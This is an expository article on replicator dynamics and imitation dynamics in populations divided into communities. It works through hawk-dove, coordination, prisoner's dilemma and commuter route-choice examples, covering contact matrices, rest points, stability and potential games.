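# Replicator dynamics in connected communities: how migration between groups changes selection

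## Population games and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members meet, earn something from each meeting, and pass their behaviour on to offspring or to imitators. A strategy is a way of behaving in a meeting, and a payoff is what a player earns from it. In the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, five years after John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals limit their fights. It is still the field's most widely used equation, as Tarnita and Traulsen note in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (2025).

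The original equation describes a single population in which every member is equally likely to meet any other. Real populations are divided into towns, herds or islands, and their members move between them. This migration might change which strategy wins, or it might change only how fast that strategy wins and how many members end up in each place. The theory of a single unstructured population is the baseline for deciding between these possibilities.

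### Games, payoffs and the population state

A two-player game consists of a list of strategies for each player and a payoff to each player for every pair of strategies. The game is symmetric if both players have the same list and a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their opponent's, so there are no separate roles such as buyer and seller. A single payoff matrix A then describes the game. Its entry a_ij is the payoff to a player using strategy i who meets a player using strategy j.

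The population state y lists the share y_i of the population that plays each strategy. The shares are never negative and add up to one, and the population is so large that they can vary continuously. If meetings are random, a player of strategy i meets a player of j with probability y_j, and therefore expects

r_i(y) = Σ_j a_ij y_j.

The average payoff in the population is r̄(y) = Σ_i y_i r_i(y). A population game consists of the strategies and their payoff functions r_i(y). These functions need not come from a matrix. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary game dynamics*, give the example of encounters in groups of more than two, where payoffs are not linear in the shares.

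With a dot for the rate of change over time, the replicator equation reads

ẏ_i = y_i (r_i(y) − r̄(y)).

A strategy's growth rate per head equals its payoff minus the average payoff. A strategy nobody plays therefore stays unplayed, since y_i = 0 makes the right-hand side zero. The logarithm of the ratio y_i / y_j also changes at the rate r_i − r_j, so a steady payoff lead of 1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.72 per unit of time. Adding the same constant to every payoff does not change the growth rates, because the average rises by the same amount.

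### One equation from births and from copying

Take reproduction first. Let n_i individuals play strategy i, let each offspring inherit the strategy of its one parent, and let r_i(y) be the net number of offspring per head in a unit of time. After a short interval δ there are n_i (1 + δ r_i) players of i, while the whole population has grown by the factor 1 + δ r̄. The new share is

y_i(t + δ) = y_i (1 + δ r_i) / (1 + δ r̄),

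and subtracting the old share leaves a change of δ y_i (r_i − r̄) / (1 + δ r̄). Divide by δ, let δ go to zero, and the replicator equation appears. The total number of individuals has dropped out. It can return in one harmless way, which Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina work out in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2022): if all growth rates scale with the same power of total numbers, the shares follow the same path at a different speed.

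Now suppose that nobody is born and nobody dies. From time to time a player looks at a randomly chosen member of the population. If that person earns more, the player switches to their strategy at a rate equal to the payoff difference; otherwise nothing happens. Between strategies i and j all the traffic runs toward the better earner, and the net gain of i from j is y_i y_j (r_i − r_j), which is negative when j earns more. Summing over all j gives

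ẏ_i = Σ_j y_i y_j (r_i − r_j) = y_i (r_i − r̄),

because the shares add up to one. This is why a biologist and a student of social learning can use the same equation. For the biologist payoff means offspring, and for the student of social learning it means whatever makes a person worth imitating.

Other copying rules lead to the same place. Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020), in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, let players copy at a rate equal to a constant plus the payoff of the person copied. Under this rule people also copy others who earn no more than they do, but in a single population the surplus flows cancel. (They need not cancel once copying runs between communities.)

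The rate must, however, be linear in payoffs. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) derives the equation from individual copying events and finds that a nonlinear response to the payoff difference, such as the S-shaped Fermi function, no longer yields it. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe an extreme case in which players always copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference. A strategy then grows when it beats the median payoff rather than the mean. With only two strategies, any rule that moves players, on balance, toward the better-paid strategy pushes the shares in the same direction as the replicator equation, and only the pace differs.

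Long time steps are a more serious problem. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, studied two-strategy congestion games, in which a strategy's payoff falls as more people choose it. Their reproduction model settles at equilibrium at any step length. With long steps, their copying model can overshoot, oscillate and, for some payoffs, become chaotic. The continuous equation thus reliably describes social learning only when few people revise their strategy at a time.

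### Equilibrium and stability

A rest point is a state at which no share changes. Under the replicator equation, this means that each strategy is either absent or earns the average. All strategies in use then earn the same, which is the definition of a restricted Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no unused strategy would earn more. Rest points are therefore guaranteed to be Nash equilibria only when every strategy is in use, although Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, identify the two without this restriction. For example, a population where everyone plays the same bad strategy is at rest because there is nobody better to copy.

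Such a population is fragile. Introduce a few players of a more profitable strategy and they multiply. To make this precise, call a rest point stable if populations that start close to it remain close, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. Hofbauer and Sigmund collect the main facts under the name of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
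- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population starts with all strategies present and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
- A strict Nash equilibrium, where everyone plays one strategy and any other would earn less, is asymptotically stable.

None of the converses holds. In particular a Nash equilibrium may be unstable, so a stronger condition is useful. A state ŷ is evolutionarily stable, in the definition that Govaert, Zino and Tegling use in *Population games on dynamic community networks* (2022), if

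Σ_i ŷ_i r_i(y) > Σ_i y_i r_i(y)

for every state y close to ŷ but different from it. Imagine that the population has drifted to y. A small group that mixed its strategies in the old proportions ŷ would now earn more than the average member.

This condition makes ŷ asymptotically stable. To see why, consider L(y) = Σ_i ŷ_i ln y_i, which has its only maximum at y = ŷ. Under the replicator equation, L changes at the rate Σ_i ŷ_i (r_i − r̄), which is the left side of the inequality minus the right. This rate is positive near ŷ, so L keeps rising and the population converges to ŷ. For payoffs that come from a matrix, Hofbauer and Sigmund add that an evolutionarily stable state with every strategy in use attracts every population that starts with every strategy present.

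Every evolutionarily stable state is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a restricted equilibrium. With two strategies, a state is asymptotically stable exactly when it is evolutionarily stable. With three or more, an asymptotically stable state may not be evolutionarily stable, and the population may not converge at all. In rock-scissors-paper, the only Nash equilibrium gives each strategy a third of the population. If a win has a payoff of 0.55 and a loss has a payoff of −1, the population spirals away from that state and passes close to all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors in turn.

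### Three games with two strategies

With two strategies a single number, the share y_1 of the first strategy, describes the population. Write the payoffs as a, b / c, d, with the first strategy's row before the slash. The replicator equation becomes

ẏ_1 = y_1 (1 − y_1)(r_1 − r_2), where r_1 − r_2 = (a − c) y_1 + (b − d)(1 − y_1).

The dynamics depend only on the differences a − c and b − d. If these have opposite signs, the two strategies earn the same payoff at y_1 = (d − b) / (d − b + a − c). Unless the strategies always earn the same payoff, either one takes over from every mixed start, the two coexist at a stable mix, or the winner depends on the starting point.

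In the **hawk-dove** game, two animals contest a territory. A hawk fights for it, and a dove shares it with another dove or yields it to a hawk.

| Payoff to | against hawk | against dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1 | 7 |
| Dove | 5 | 6 |

Govaert and colleagues use these numbers in a simulation. The numbers fit the standard hawk-dove story, as Miękisz tells it in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (2018), if a territory is worth 2, a fight costs 10, and everyone gets an extra 5 regardless of the result. Two hawks split the value and the cost equally, so each gets (2 − 10)/2 + 5 = 1.

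When a share y_1 of the population are hawks, hawks earn 7 − 6y_1 on average and doves earn 6 − y_1, so ẏ_1 = y_1 (1 − y_1)(1 − 5y_1). The payoffs are equal at 20% hawks, where everyone earns 5.8. Hawks spread when they are 10% of the population, because they earn 6.4 and doves earn 5.9, and decline when they are 50%, because they earn 4 and doves earn 5.5. The mix is evolutionarily stable, since the left side of the defining inequality exceeds the right by 5(0.2 − y_1)², which is positive everywhere except at the mix itself. A small deviation from the mix halves about every 0.87 units of time. Selection does not maximise the average payoff here, which is 6 − 5y_1². A population of doves alone would earn 6, but a single hawk among them would earn 7, so hawks would spread.

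In a **coordination game**, players do best by matching each other, as when two people must choose the same meeting place or technical standard.

| Payoff to | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 |

Players of A expect 4y_1 and players of B expect 3 − y_1, so ẏ_1 = y_1 (1 − y_1)(5y_1 − 3). The payoffs are equal at 60% A, but this time the mixed state is a threshold. At 65% A, strategy A earns 2.6 against 2.35 for B and takes over. At 55%, it earns 2.2 against 2.45 and dies out. The mixed state is a Nash equilibrium, but any small deviation from it grows. All-A and all-B are both evolutionarily stable.

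The basin of attraction of a rest point is the set of starting states from which the population ends up there. The basin of all-A consists of the states with more than 60% A-players, and the basin of all-B consists of the states with less. All-A is payoff dominant because its members earn 4 each, while members of an all-B population earn 3. But B is risk dominant in the sense developed by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which means that it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy (2.5 rather than 2). In two-strategy coordination games the risk-dominant strategy always has the larger basin, because it earns more at the half-and-half state and its basin therefore extends beyond that state.

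Under the replicator equation, the starting state determines which of the two conventions prevails. In models with random mistakes, the long-run outcome depends instead on who meets whom. Roca and colleagues report that the risk-dominant convention prevails in the long run when everyone plays everyone before selection acts. In one model where each player met only a single partner before selection acted, the payoff-dominant convention prevailed, though later work found that this result depends on population size and on how often players err.

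In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. A player earns a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Payoff to | against cooperator | against defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 |

Cooperators have an expected payoff of 3y_1 and defectors 1 + 4y_1. Cooperators therefore earn 1 + y_1 less in every state, so defection spreads from any initial state that includes defectors. If cooperators start at 99% of the population, they fall to 1% after about 6.6 units of time, and the average payoff falls throughout, from nearly 3 to nearly 1. All-cooperate is a rest point and a restricted Nash equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. All-defect is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is evolutionarily stable.

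### Everyone meets everyone

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind these results: an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutation, and growth linear in payoff differences. Because meetings are random, each player's payoff depends on the strategy mix of the whole population. In the copying derivation, random meetings also mean that each player compares payoffs with a random member of that population and may imitate them.

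If the coordination game is played in a population of two equal halves, with 70% A-players in the first and 50% in the second, 60% play A overall. When everyone meets everyone equally often, both strategies earn 2.4 and selection favours neither. When people meet and copy only within their own half, A earns 2.8 in the first half and the other strategy earns 2.3, so A takes over there. In the second half, A earns 2.0 and the other strategy earns 2.5, so A disappears.

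## Communities, and who copies whom

When people in the example of the two halves stopped dealing with the other half, both whom they played against and whom they copied changed. These can change separately. In a model by Como and colleagues, only copying follows community lines, while a player's payoff depends on their strategy and on the strategy mix of the whole population. In this model both strategies would earn 2.4 in both halves even if nobody copied anyone from the other half, so A would neither take over the first half nor vanish from the second.

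### Fixed communities and the contact matrix

Every member of the population belongs to one community, and nobody moves between communities. A community can be a place or, as Como and colleagues suggest, an age group, gender or social circle whose members learn mostly from people like themselves. The share of the whole population that belongs to community h and plays strategy i is x_ih. Adding these shares over strategies gives the community's size, η_h = Σ_i x_ih, and adding them over communities gives the population state, y_i = Σ_h x_ih. The community's composition is z_ih = x_ih / η_h. If a community contains half the population and 60% of its members play strategy 1, then x_1h is 0.3 and z_1h is 0.6.

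The contact matrix W has an entry W_hk, zero or positive, for every ordered pair of communities. Players of i in community h meet players of j in community k at the rate

x_ih W_hk x_jk.

A member of h therefore meets members of k at the rate W_hk η_k, so a large community supplies more contacts than a small one with the same entry in W. The diagonal entries W_hh are always positive, so people meet some members of their own community.

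In W_hk, the first index is the community of the person who may copy, and the second is the community of the person they observe. If teenagers watch adults but adults ignore teenagers, the entry for teenagers observing adults is large and the reverse entry is small. A symmetric matrix, with W_hk = W_kh, suits conversations in which both sides learn something. The network is connected if influence can travel from any community to any other, directly or through others.

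### The imitation equation

When a player of j meets a player of i, they learn what the other earns and switch to i at a rate f_ji that depends only on the two payoffs. The flow into strategy i within community h, from meetings with community k, is then x_jh W_hk x_ik f_ji. The opposite flow, of i-players in h who copy j-players in k, is x_ih W_hk x_jk f_ij. Summing over all strategies j and all communities k gives

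ẋ_ih = Σ_j Σ_k (x_jh W_hk x_ik f_ji − x_ih W_hk x_jk f_ij).

People who copy change their strategy but stay in their community, so community sizes remain constant. A strategy that is missing from one community can now enter it from another, but a strategy that nobody in the population plays still cannot appear.

Como and colleagues allow many copying rates. They mainly require that, between any two strategies, people copy the one with the higher payoff at the higher rate. The S-shaped responses that do not produce the replicator equation in a single population still meet this requirement.

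To get a replicator equation, let the copying rate again be a constant plus the payoff of the person copied, f_ij = c + r_j, with c large enough to keep the rate positive. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls such rules imitation of success. A player who follows one needs to know only what the other person earns. Substituting the rate into the imitation equation gives

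ẋ_ih = η_h r_i Σ_k W_hk x_ik − x_ih Σ_j r_j Σ_k W_hk x_jk + c Σ_k W_hk (η_h x_ik − η_k x_ih).

The first term counts the people in h who copy an i-player, and the second counts the i-players in h who copy anyone. People who copy someone with their own strategy are counted in both terms, so they cancel. The third term, c Σ_k W_hk η_h η_k (z_ik − z_ih), does not involve payoffs. It pulls the composition of h toward the compositions of the communities that its members observe. Random swaps of people between communities would have the same effect on h. With a single community and W = 1, the third term is zero, leaving the ordinary replicator equation.

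Como and colleagues omit the third term from the equation. Their version is exact if c = 0, or if r_i stands for payoffs that already include c. Govaert and colleagues use the same version and assume that all payoffs are positive. They point out that adding a constant to every payoff can always make them positive and leaves the restricted Nash equilibria unchanged. However, the constant does change the path. It would have no effect in a single population, but here it makes people copy across community lines more often, so the communities' compositions become alike faster.

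### Two routes to work

Sandholm's standard example of a population game is a road network in which each commuter's delay depends on how many others take the same roads. In a simple case, there are two routes. The highway takes 20 + 30y_1 minutes, where y_1 is the share of commuters who use it, so the trip takes 20 minutes when the highway is empty and 50 when everyone uses it. The back road always takes 35. If the payoff is the time left out of an hour, in units of ten minutes, it is r_1 = 4 − 3y_1 for the highway and r_2 = 2.5 for the back road.

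Let the commuters belong to two communities of equal size, a and b. In a, 60% take the highway, and in b, 20% do, so

x_1a = 0.3, x_2a = 0.2, x_1b = 0.1, x_2b = 0.4.

Overall 40% take the highway, which earns 2.8 and is therefore the better route. Let W_aa = W_bb = 1 and W_ab = W_ba = 0.5: any given pair of commuters compares notes half as often if they belong to different communities. With c = 0, the highway's share in a changes at the rate

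ẋ_1a = x_2a (W_aa x_1a + W_ab x_1b) r_1 − x_1a (W_aa x_2a + W_ab x_2b) r_2
= 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.05) × 2.8 − 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.2) × 2.5
= 0.196 − 0.300 = −0.104.

The highway loses users in a even though it is faster. Members of a who talk to members of b mostly meet back-road drivers, and under imitation of success they often copy those drivers despite their lower earnings. The same calculation for b gives +0.155, because b's back-road drivers meet many highway users from a. In the whole population, the highway gains 0.051 per unit of time.

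### Copying only those who earn more

The other copying rule in the model is the payoff-gap rule from the single population: f_ij = r_j − r_i if this is positive, and zero otherwise. Sandholm calls it pairwise proportional imitation and credits it to Dirk Helbing and Karl Schlag. Between communities it no longer gives the same result as imitation of success, as the change in highway use per unit of time shows:

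| Copying rule | Community a | Community b | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of success, c = 0 | −0.104 | +0.155 | +0.051 |
| Imitation of success, c = 1 | −0.154 | +0.205 | +0.051 |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | +0.021 | +0.030 | +0.051 |

The difference comes from copying that ignores who earns more. Imitation of success is pairwise proportional imitation plus extra copying in both directions, at a rate of c plus the lower of the two payoffs. The extra copying cancels within one community, as it does in a single population, but not between a and b, because a has more highway users than b. With c = 0, it lowers highway use in a by 0.125 per unit of time and raises it in b by the same amount.

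The totals agree because W is symmetric. Let M_ij = Σ_h Σ_k x_ih W_hk x_jk be the overall rate at which players of i meet players of j. With a symmetric matrix the meeting rate is the same in both directions, and the imitation equation, summed over communities, becomes

ẏ_i = Σ_j M_ij (f_ji − f_ij) = Σ_j M_ij (r_i − r_j)

under either rule. If every entry of W is 1, M_ij is y_i y_j and the whole population follows the ordinary replicator equation exactly, however its members are divided. In the road example the meeting rate is 0.17 instead of 0.24, because users of different routes meet less often, so the highway gains 0.051 instead of 0.072. With two strategies and a symmetric matrix, then, dividing people into communities can slow selection in the whole population but cannot reverse its direction.

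The slower route can gain users overall if the matrix is one-sided. Suppose members of a still learn from b but members of b no longer learn from a, so that W_ba = 0. Under imitation of success with c = 0, the highway still loses 0.104 in a but now gains only 0.012 in b, so it loses users in the population as a whole. Under pairwise proportional imitation, the highway still gains, by 0.033.

The rules also differ when all payoffs are equal. For example, the two halves might start with 70% and 50% A-players, with copying allowed between them and both strategies earning 2.4. Nobody switches under pairwise proportional imitation, but under imitation of success people keep copying others who earn the same, so both halves move toward 60% A-players.

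It would therefore help to know which rule people follow. Sandholm lists another, in which dissatisfied players copy whomever they meet, at a rate that falls as their own payoff rises. Its linear form also gives the replicator equation in a single population. But under this rule the extra copying between communities weakens as payoffs rise, whereas under imitation of success it strengthens. The evidence does not settle which rule people follow. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), the studies it discusses do not test the proportional rule itself, which remains a modelling assumption. The model also assumes that people compare average payoffs, but this matters less, at least in a single population, because *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* derives the same equation for people who compare only their payoffs at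 that moment.

### Meeting to play and meeting to copy

An "encounter" can be a meeting in which people play the game and earn a payoff, or one in which a person learns what somebody else does and earns. In the model of Como and colleagues, W governs only the second kind. Govaert and colleagues describe people as also earning their payoffs in the encounters governed by W, but their payoff functions depend only on the population state. The description and the functions are consistent if people play against random members of the whole population and W describes separate conversations. If commuters in the road example instead played against the people they meet under W, highway users would make up 47% of the opponents of a member of community a and 33% of the opponents of a member of community b, compared with 40% of the population.

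Work on games in networks distinguishes the interaction graph, which records who plays whom, from the replacement graph, which records whose strategy can replace whose. The model in *Bribery games on inter-dependent regular networks* needs both graphs because people in different social roles play against each other but copy strategies only from people in their own role.

The model of Como and colleagues fits a congested road well when drivers hear about the other route from friends or colleagues. The delay depends on everyone's choices, because strangers slow a driver down as much as friends do, but these drivers learn within their own circle. The model fits less well when drivers get their information from a public source. In *A Study of Driver's Route Choice Behavior Based on Evolutionary Game Theory*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2014) simulated drivers who choose between two routes with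 the help of an electronic message sign. Friends and strangers can all read the sign, and a driver who trusts it can take a road that none of their friends use.

The model does not fit a local convention. If a village greets with a handshake, a villager does well to offer a hand, whatever people do elsewhere. Suppose the greeting follows the coordination game and people interact only within their own half of the population. In the half with 50% A-players, selection would then clearly favor B, but the model gives both strategies the same payoff and so predicts no selection. The model may fit a technical standard better, if the standard's value depends on its total number of users.

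### Three neighbouring models

In a multi-population game each population has its own payoffs and copies only within itself. Buyers and sellers are a natural example: what a buyer earns depends on the sellers, but a buyer learns how to bargain from other buyers. Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, use the standard equation, which in the present notation reads

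ż_ih = z_ih (r_ih − Σ_j z_jh r_jh).

Here r_ih is the payoff to strategy i in population h, and it may depend on the composition of every population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above the average in its own population. W does not appear, and a strategy missing from one population cannot enter it from another.

The two models overlap when all entries of W off the diagonal are zero. The replicator form above then reduces to

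ż_ih = W_hh η_h z_ih (r_i − Σ_j z_jh r_j),

a multi-population equation in which all populations happen to have the same payoff functions. The factor W_hh η_h sets a separate speed for each community. Such factors are harmless in a single population, but Sandholm warns that with several populations they can change which states are stable.

Who plays whom also affects stability in these games. Song and colleagues drew payoffs at random for two populations with two strategies each. A quarter of the games have an equilibrium at which both populations mix their strategies, whether all payoffs come from encounters between the populations or all come from encounters within them. Such an equilibrium is never asymptotically stable when the encounters are between populations, but it is asymptotically stable in a quarter of the cases where it exists when they are within populations.

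In other community models, everyone plays the same game, but each player's payoff depends on the mix of strategies in or near their own community. Selection can then favour different strategies in different communities, as it did in the two isolated halves.

Graph models, finally, give each individual a particular set of neighbours, with whom they both play and compete. If everyone has k neighbours, the shares approximately follow a replicator equation with altered payoffs:

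ẏ_i = y_i (Σ_j y_j (a_ij + m_ij) − r̄).

*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* explains the correction m_ij as the effect of local competition, in which i-players benefit from getting more from their own kind and from j-players, and from j-players getting less. Como and colleagues also call their equation the replicator equation on graphs, but it keeps the payoffs the same and changes who copies whom.

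The correction depends on how strategies spread. Suppose that a random individual dies and the neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their payoffs. Then

m_ij(k) = [(k + 1) a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − (k + 1) a_jj] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, extended this to graphs where everyone within a community has the same number of neighbours, but that number can differ between communities, such as three in one and five in another. Cassese averages the corrections, weighting each community by its share of the population. The approximation requires a graph of at least 100,000 individuals, few links between communities, and payoffs that only slightly affect who takes an empty place.

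Cassese applied the equation to a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a benefit. Under the death-and-replacement rule, cooperation can persist if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the average number of neighbours. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If half the population has three neighbours and half has five, the average is 4, but selection favours cooperation under Cassese's equation once the ratio exceeds about 3.5. If the two halves were unconnected, cooperation would need a ratio above 3 in one and above 5 in the other.

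Cassese's equation averages over communities, so it tracks only each strategy's share of the whole population and assumes that share is the same in every community. This is reasonable if the few links between communities even out their compositions faster than selection drives them apart. If selection is faster, cooperators could flourish among people with three neighbours and die out among people with five, and an equation for the whole population would not show the difference.

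## Equilibria when communities are fixed

In a single population, imitation comes to rest only at restricted Nash equilibria, where all strategies in use have the same payoff. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017) showed this for a wide class of copying rules in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*. Como and colleagues proved that dividing the population into communities creates no new rest points, as long as the network is connected and payoffs depend only on the strategy mix of the whole population. Under these conditions, a strategy with a lower payoff cannot survive at rest alongside better ones, even among people who rarely see them.

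### Rest points on a connected network

Their Theorem 1 covers every copying rule that favours the better-paid of two strategies and treats equally paid ones alike. The contact matrix W need not be symmetric. Under these assumptions:

- Every rest point is a restricted Nash equilibrium of the whole population.
- Every balanced state in which all strategies in use earn the same is a rest point.
- If people copy at a positive rate whatever the payoffs, there are no other rest points, so every community has the same composition.
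- If people never copy someone who earns the same as they do, a restricted Nash equilibrium is a rest point however its players are spread over the communities.

To prove the first claim, suppose the population is at rest but some communities lack the highest-payoff strategy in use. Because the network is connected, at least one of them observes a community that has it. Some members of the community without it would copy the strategy, raising its share there from zero, so the population would not be at rest. The highest-payoff strategy is therefore present in every community.

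Now let i be the worst-paid strategy in use, and suppose that it earns less than the best. Let g_h = Σ_j f_ij x_jh, which counts the members of community h, each weighted by the rate at which an i-player would copy them. Strategy i loses players in h at the rate x_ih Σ_k W_hk g_k. It gains them at a rate of at most g_h Σ_k W_hk x_ik, because nobody switches to the worst strategy faster than its players switch away. At rest the losses equal the gains, so

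x_ih / g_h ≤ Σ_k q_hk (x_ik / g_k), where q_hk = W_hk g_k / Σ_l W_hl g_l.

Because the weights q_hk add up to one, the ratio x_ih / g_h in each community is at most a weighted average of the ratios in the communities its members observe. In the community with the highest ratio, this is possible only if every community observed there has the same ratio. The same holds for the communities that those observe, and so on through the whole connected network, so the ratio is equal everywhere and the gains reach their upper limit. That requires people to switch between i and the best-paid strategy equally fast in both directions, which they do only if the two earn the same.

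The claim about composition is easiest to see when people copy anyone who earns the same at a common rate μ. Once all payoffs are equal, the imitation equation reduces to

ż_ih = μ Σ_k W_hk η_k (z_ik − z_ih).

Each community drifts toward the compositions its members observe, and the drift stops only when all communities have the same composition. If the rates differ between pairs of strategies, the averaging argument also works across strategies instead of communities.

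### When some communities learn from nobody

Como and colleagues use a game with constant payoffs to show why the network must be connected. A good strategy always earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. When two players with different strategies meet, the one with the bad strategy switches at rate 2 and the one with the good strategy at rate 1. If communities a and b are isolated, everyone in a can play the bad strategy while everyone in b plays the good one. This is a rest point, even though the two strategies earn different payoffs.

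One-way copying has a stranger effect. Let members of b observe a, while members of a observe only each other and all play the bad strategy. They have no way to learn of a better one. In b, the good strategy (number 1) changes at the rate

ẋ_1b = x_1b [W_bb (η_b − x_1b) − W_ba η_a].

The first term in the brackets is what the good strategy gains when members of b learn from one another, and the second is what it loses when they copy people in a. If a holds 70% of the population, with W_bb = 1 and W_ba = 0.2, the two terms balance when 53% of b plays the good strategy. This mix is not an equilibrium of the game, either for the whole population or within b. If W_ba instead exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, the good strategy dies out in b as well, and the bad strategy takes over the whole population even though it always earns less.

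Copying worse-paid people harms community b. If people copied only those who earn more, everyone in b would end up with the good strategy, but community a would still be stuck.

The trap in community a holds only as long as nobody there plays the good strategy. If a few players did, it would spread until it took over a and then b. But the good strategy may decline at first. If 1% of a and all of b start out playing it, it initially gains 0.005 per unit of time in a and loses 0.042 in b. Como, Fagnani and Zino simulated a similar game in *On imitation dynamics for potential population games over networks with community patterns*, and saw the better strategy's share fall for a time even in a run that ended with everyone playing it. They have no general account of the rest points on networks that are not connected, and list this as an open problem.

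### Communities that stay different

Connected communities can also differ permanently, if people never copy their equals. Como and colleagues give an example with three strategies, which one can read as three roads of different capacity. Their payoffs are

r_0 = −2y_0, r_1 = −4y_1, r_2 = −6y_2.

The only Nash equilibrium has shares of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, where every strategy earns −12/11. Como and colleagues simulated two communities with 70% and 30% of the population, W_aa = W_bb = 1 and W_ab = W_ba = 0.2. The whole population reached the equilibrium under both pairwise proportional imitation and an S-shaped rule. Each community also reached the equilibrium shares under the S-shaped rule, but the two communities kept different compositions under pairwise proportional imitation.

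Under the S-shaped rule, people copy an equally successful person at rate 1/2. Near the equilibrium, the difference between the two communities therefore shrinks at rate 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1 and halves about every 7 units of time.

Lasting differences between communities can be large, as in the example of commuters who choose between a highway and a back road. Their payoffs are equal when half of them take the highway. If 60% of community a and 20% of community b take the highway at first, as in the earlier example, the shares end at about 68% in a and 32% in b under pairwise proportional imitation. Under imitation of success, they end at 50% in both. Traffic on each road is the same under both rules, so an observer could not tell from traffic counts alone which rule the drivers follow.

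### Two strategies and symmetric contact

A rest point may be hard to reach, so the path of the whole population matters too. With a symmetric W, that path follows the population equation

ẏ_i = Σ_j M_ij (f_ji − f_ij),

where M_ij is again the rate at which i-players meet j-players. The equation holds for every copying rule in the model, not only for the two that lead to the replicator equation. With two strategies a single term remains:

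ẏ_1 = M_12 (f_21 − f_12).

The bracket has the same sign as r_1 − r_2. The factor M_12 is positive whenever both strategies are in use. It could be zero only if every community played a single strategy and no community playing the first had contact with one playing the second, but then the network would not be connected. The strategy with the higher payoff therefore always becomes more common in the population as a whole.

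The population also cannot stop changing before it reaches a state where the payoffs are equal or only one strategy is left, because M_12 stays above some positive minimum as long as y_1 stays between, say, 1% and 99%. An undivided population with the same initial shares would move toward the same state. In the coordination game, for instance, if 90% of one half and 40% of the other play A, A's total share is 65%. This is above the threshold, so A takes over both halves under any connected symmetric matrix.

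The communities do affect the speed of selection. Suppose everyone in one half plays the first strategy and everyone in the other half plays the second. If W_aa = W_bb = 1 and W_ab = W_ba = 0.01, then M_12 is 0.0025, compared with 0.25 in an undivided population, so selection starts at a hundredth of the usual speed. If W_ab and W_ba were instead 2, people would observe the other half twice as often as their own, and selection would start at twice the usual speed.

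### Unequal copying

When observation rates between communities are not symmetric, the population can move even if both strategies earn the same. In an example by Como and colleagues, each of two strategies earns the share of the population that plays the other one, so half the population plays each strategy at the mixed equilibrium. Communities a and b are equal in size, and everyone in a plays strategy 1 while everyone in b plays strategy 2. The population is therefore at its Nash equilibrium, and both strategies earn 1/2. But W_ab = 2 and W_ba = 1, so a given member of a observes a given member of b twice as often as the reverse.

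Under imitation of success with c = 0, people copy those they observe at rate 1/2. Strategy 1 then loses players in a and gains them in b:

ẋ_1a = −(1/2 × 2 × 1/2) × 1/2 = −1/4,
ẋ_1b = (1/2 × 1 × 1/2) × 1/2 = +1/8.

The share of strategy 1 in the whole population falls at a rate of 1/8, away from the equilibrium. The departure is temporary because, in this game, a strategy earns more as it becomes rarer. In numerical integration, the share falls to about 43% before returning to half.

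In a coordination game, selection does not return the population to the mixed equilibrium after a disturbance. When the two halves again have 70% and 50% A-players, A's total share is exactly at its 60% threshold. If members of the first half observe the second half twice as often as members of the second observe the first, A loses 0.24 per unit of time in the first half and gains only 0.12 in the second. Its total share falls below 60%, and B takes over in both halves. If members of the second half observe the other half more often instead, A's share rises above 60% and A takes over. Both networks are connected and have the same rest points, but which convention takes over depends on which half observes the other more often.

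Pairwise proportional imitation rules this effect out, because nobody copies an equal or a worse earner.

### Potential games

With two strategies, whatever one gains the other loses, but with three, a strategy can gain from one rival while losing to another. Its net change then depends on how often its players meet each rival. Suppose that three strategies always earn 3, 2 and 1. Half the population forms community a, where everyone plays the best strategy. The other half forms community b, where the middle and worst strategies have equal shares. The population's average payoff is 2.25, so in an undivided population the middle strategy would shrink at a rate of 0.0625. With W_aa = W_bb = 1 and W_ab = W_ba = 0.2, the middle strategy gains 0.0625 from the worst and loses only 0.025 to the best. It therefore grows at first, although it earns less than the average.

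To prove convergence with three or more strategies, one needs some other quantity that always rises. Potential games have one. A population game is a potential game if there is a function Φ(y), the potential, such that for every pair of strategies

r_i − r_j = ∂Φ/∂y_i − ∂Φ/∂y_j.

When a few people switch from j to i, the potential rises if i earns more and falls if i earns less.

Sandholm (2009) points out in *Large Population Potential Games* that every game with two strategies is a potential game. Its potential is the integral of r_1 − r_2 from 0 to y_1. For the hawk-dove game this gives y_1 − 2.5y_1², which peaks at the equilibrium of 20% hawks. For the coordination game it gives 2.5y_1² − 3y_1, which is lowest at the threshold of 60% and has a peak at each end. The potential is higher at all-B (0) than at all-A (−0.5) even though people earn more at all-A, so a rising potential does not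 guarantee rising average payoffs.

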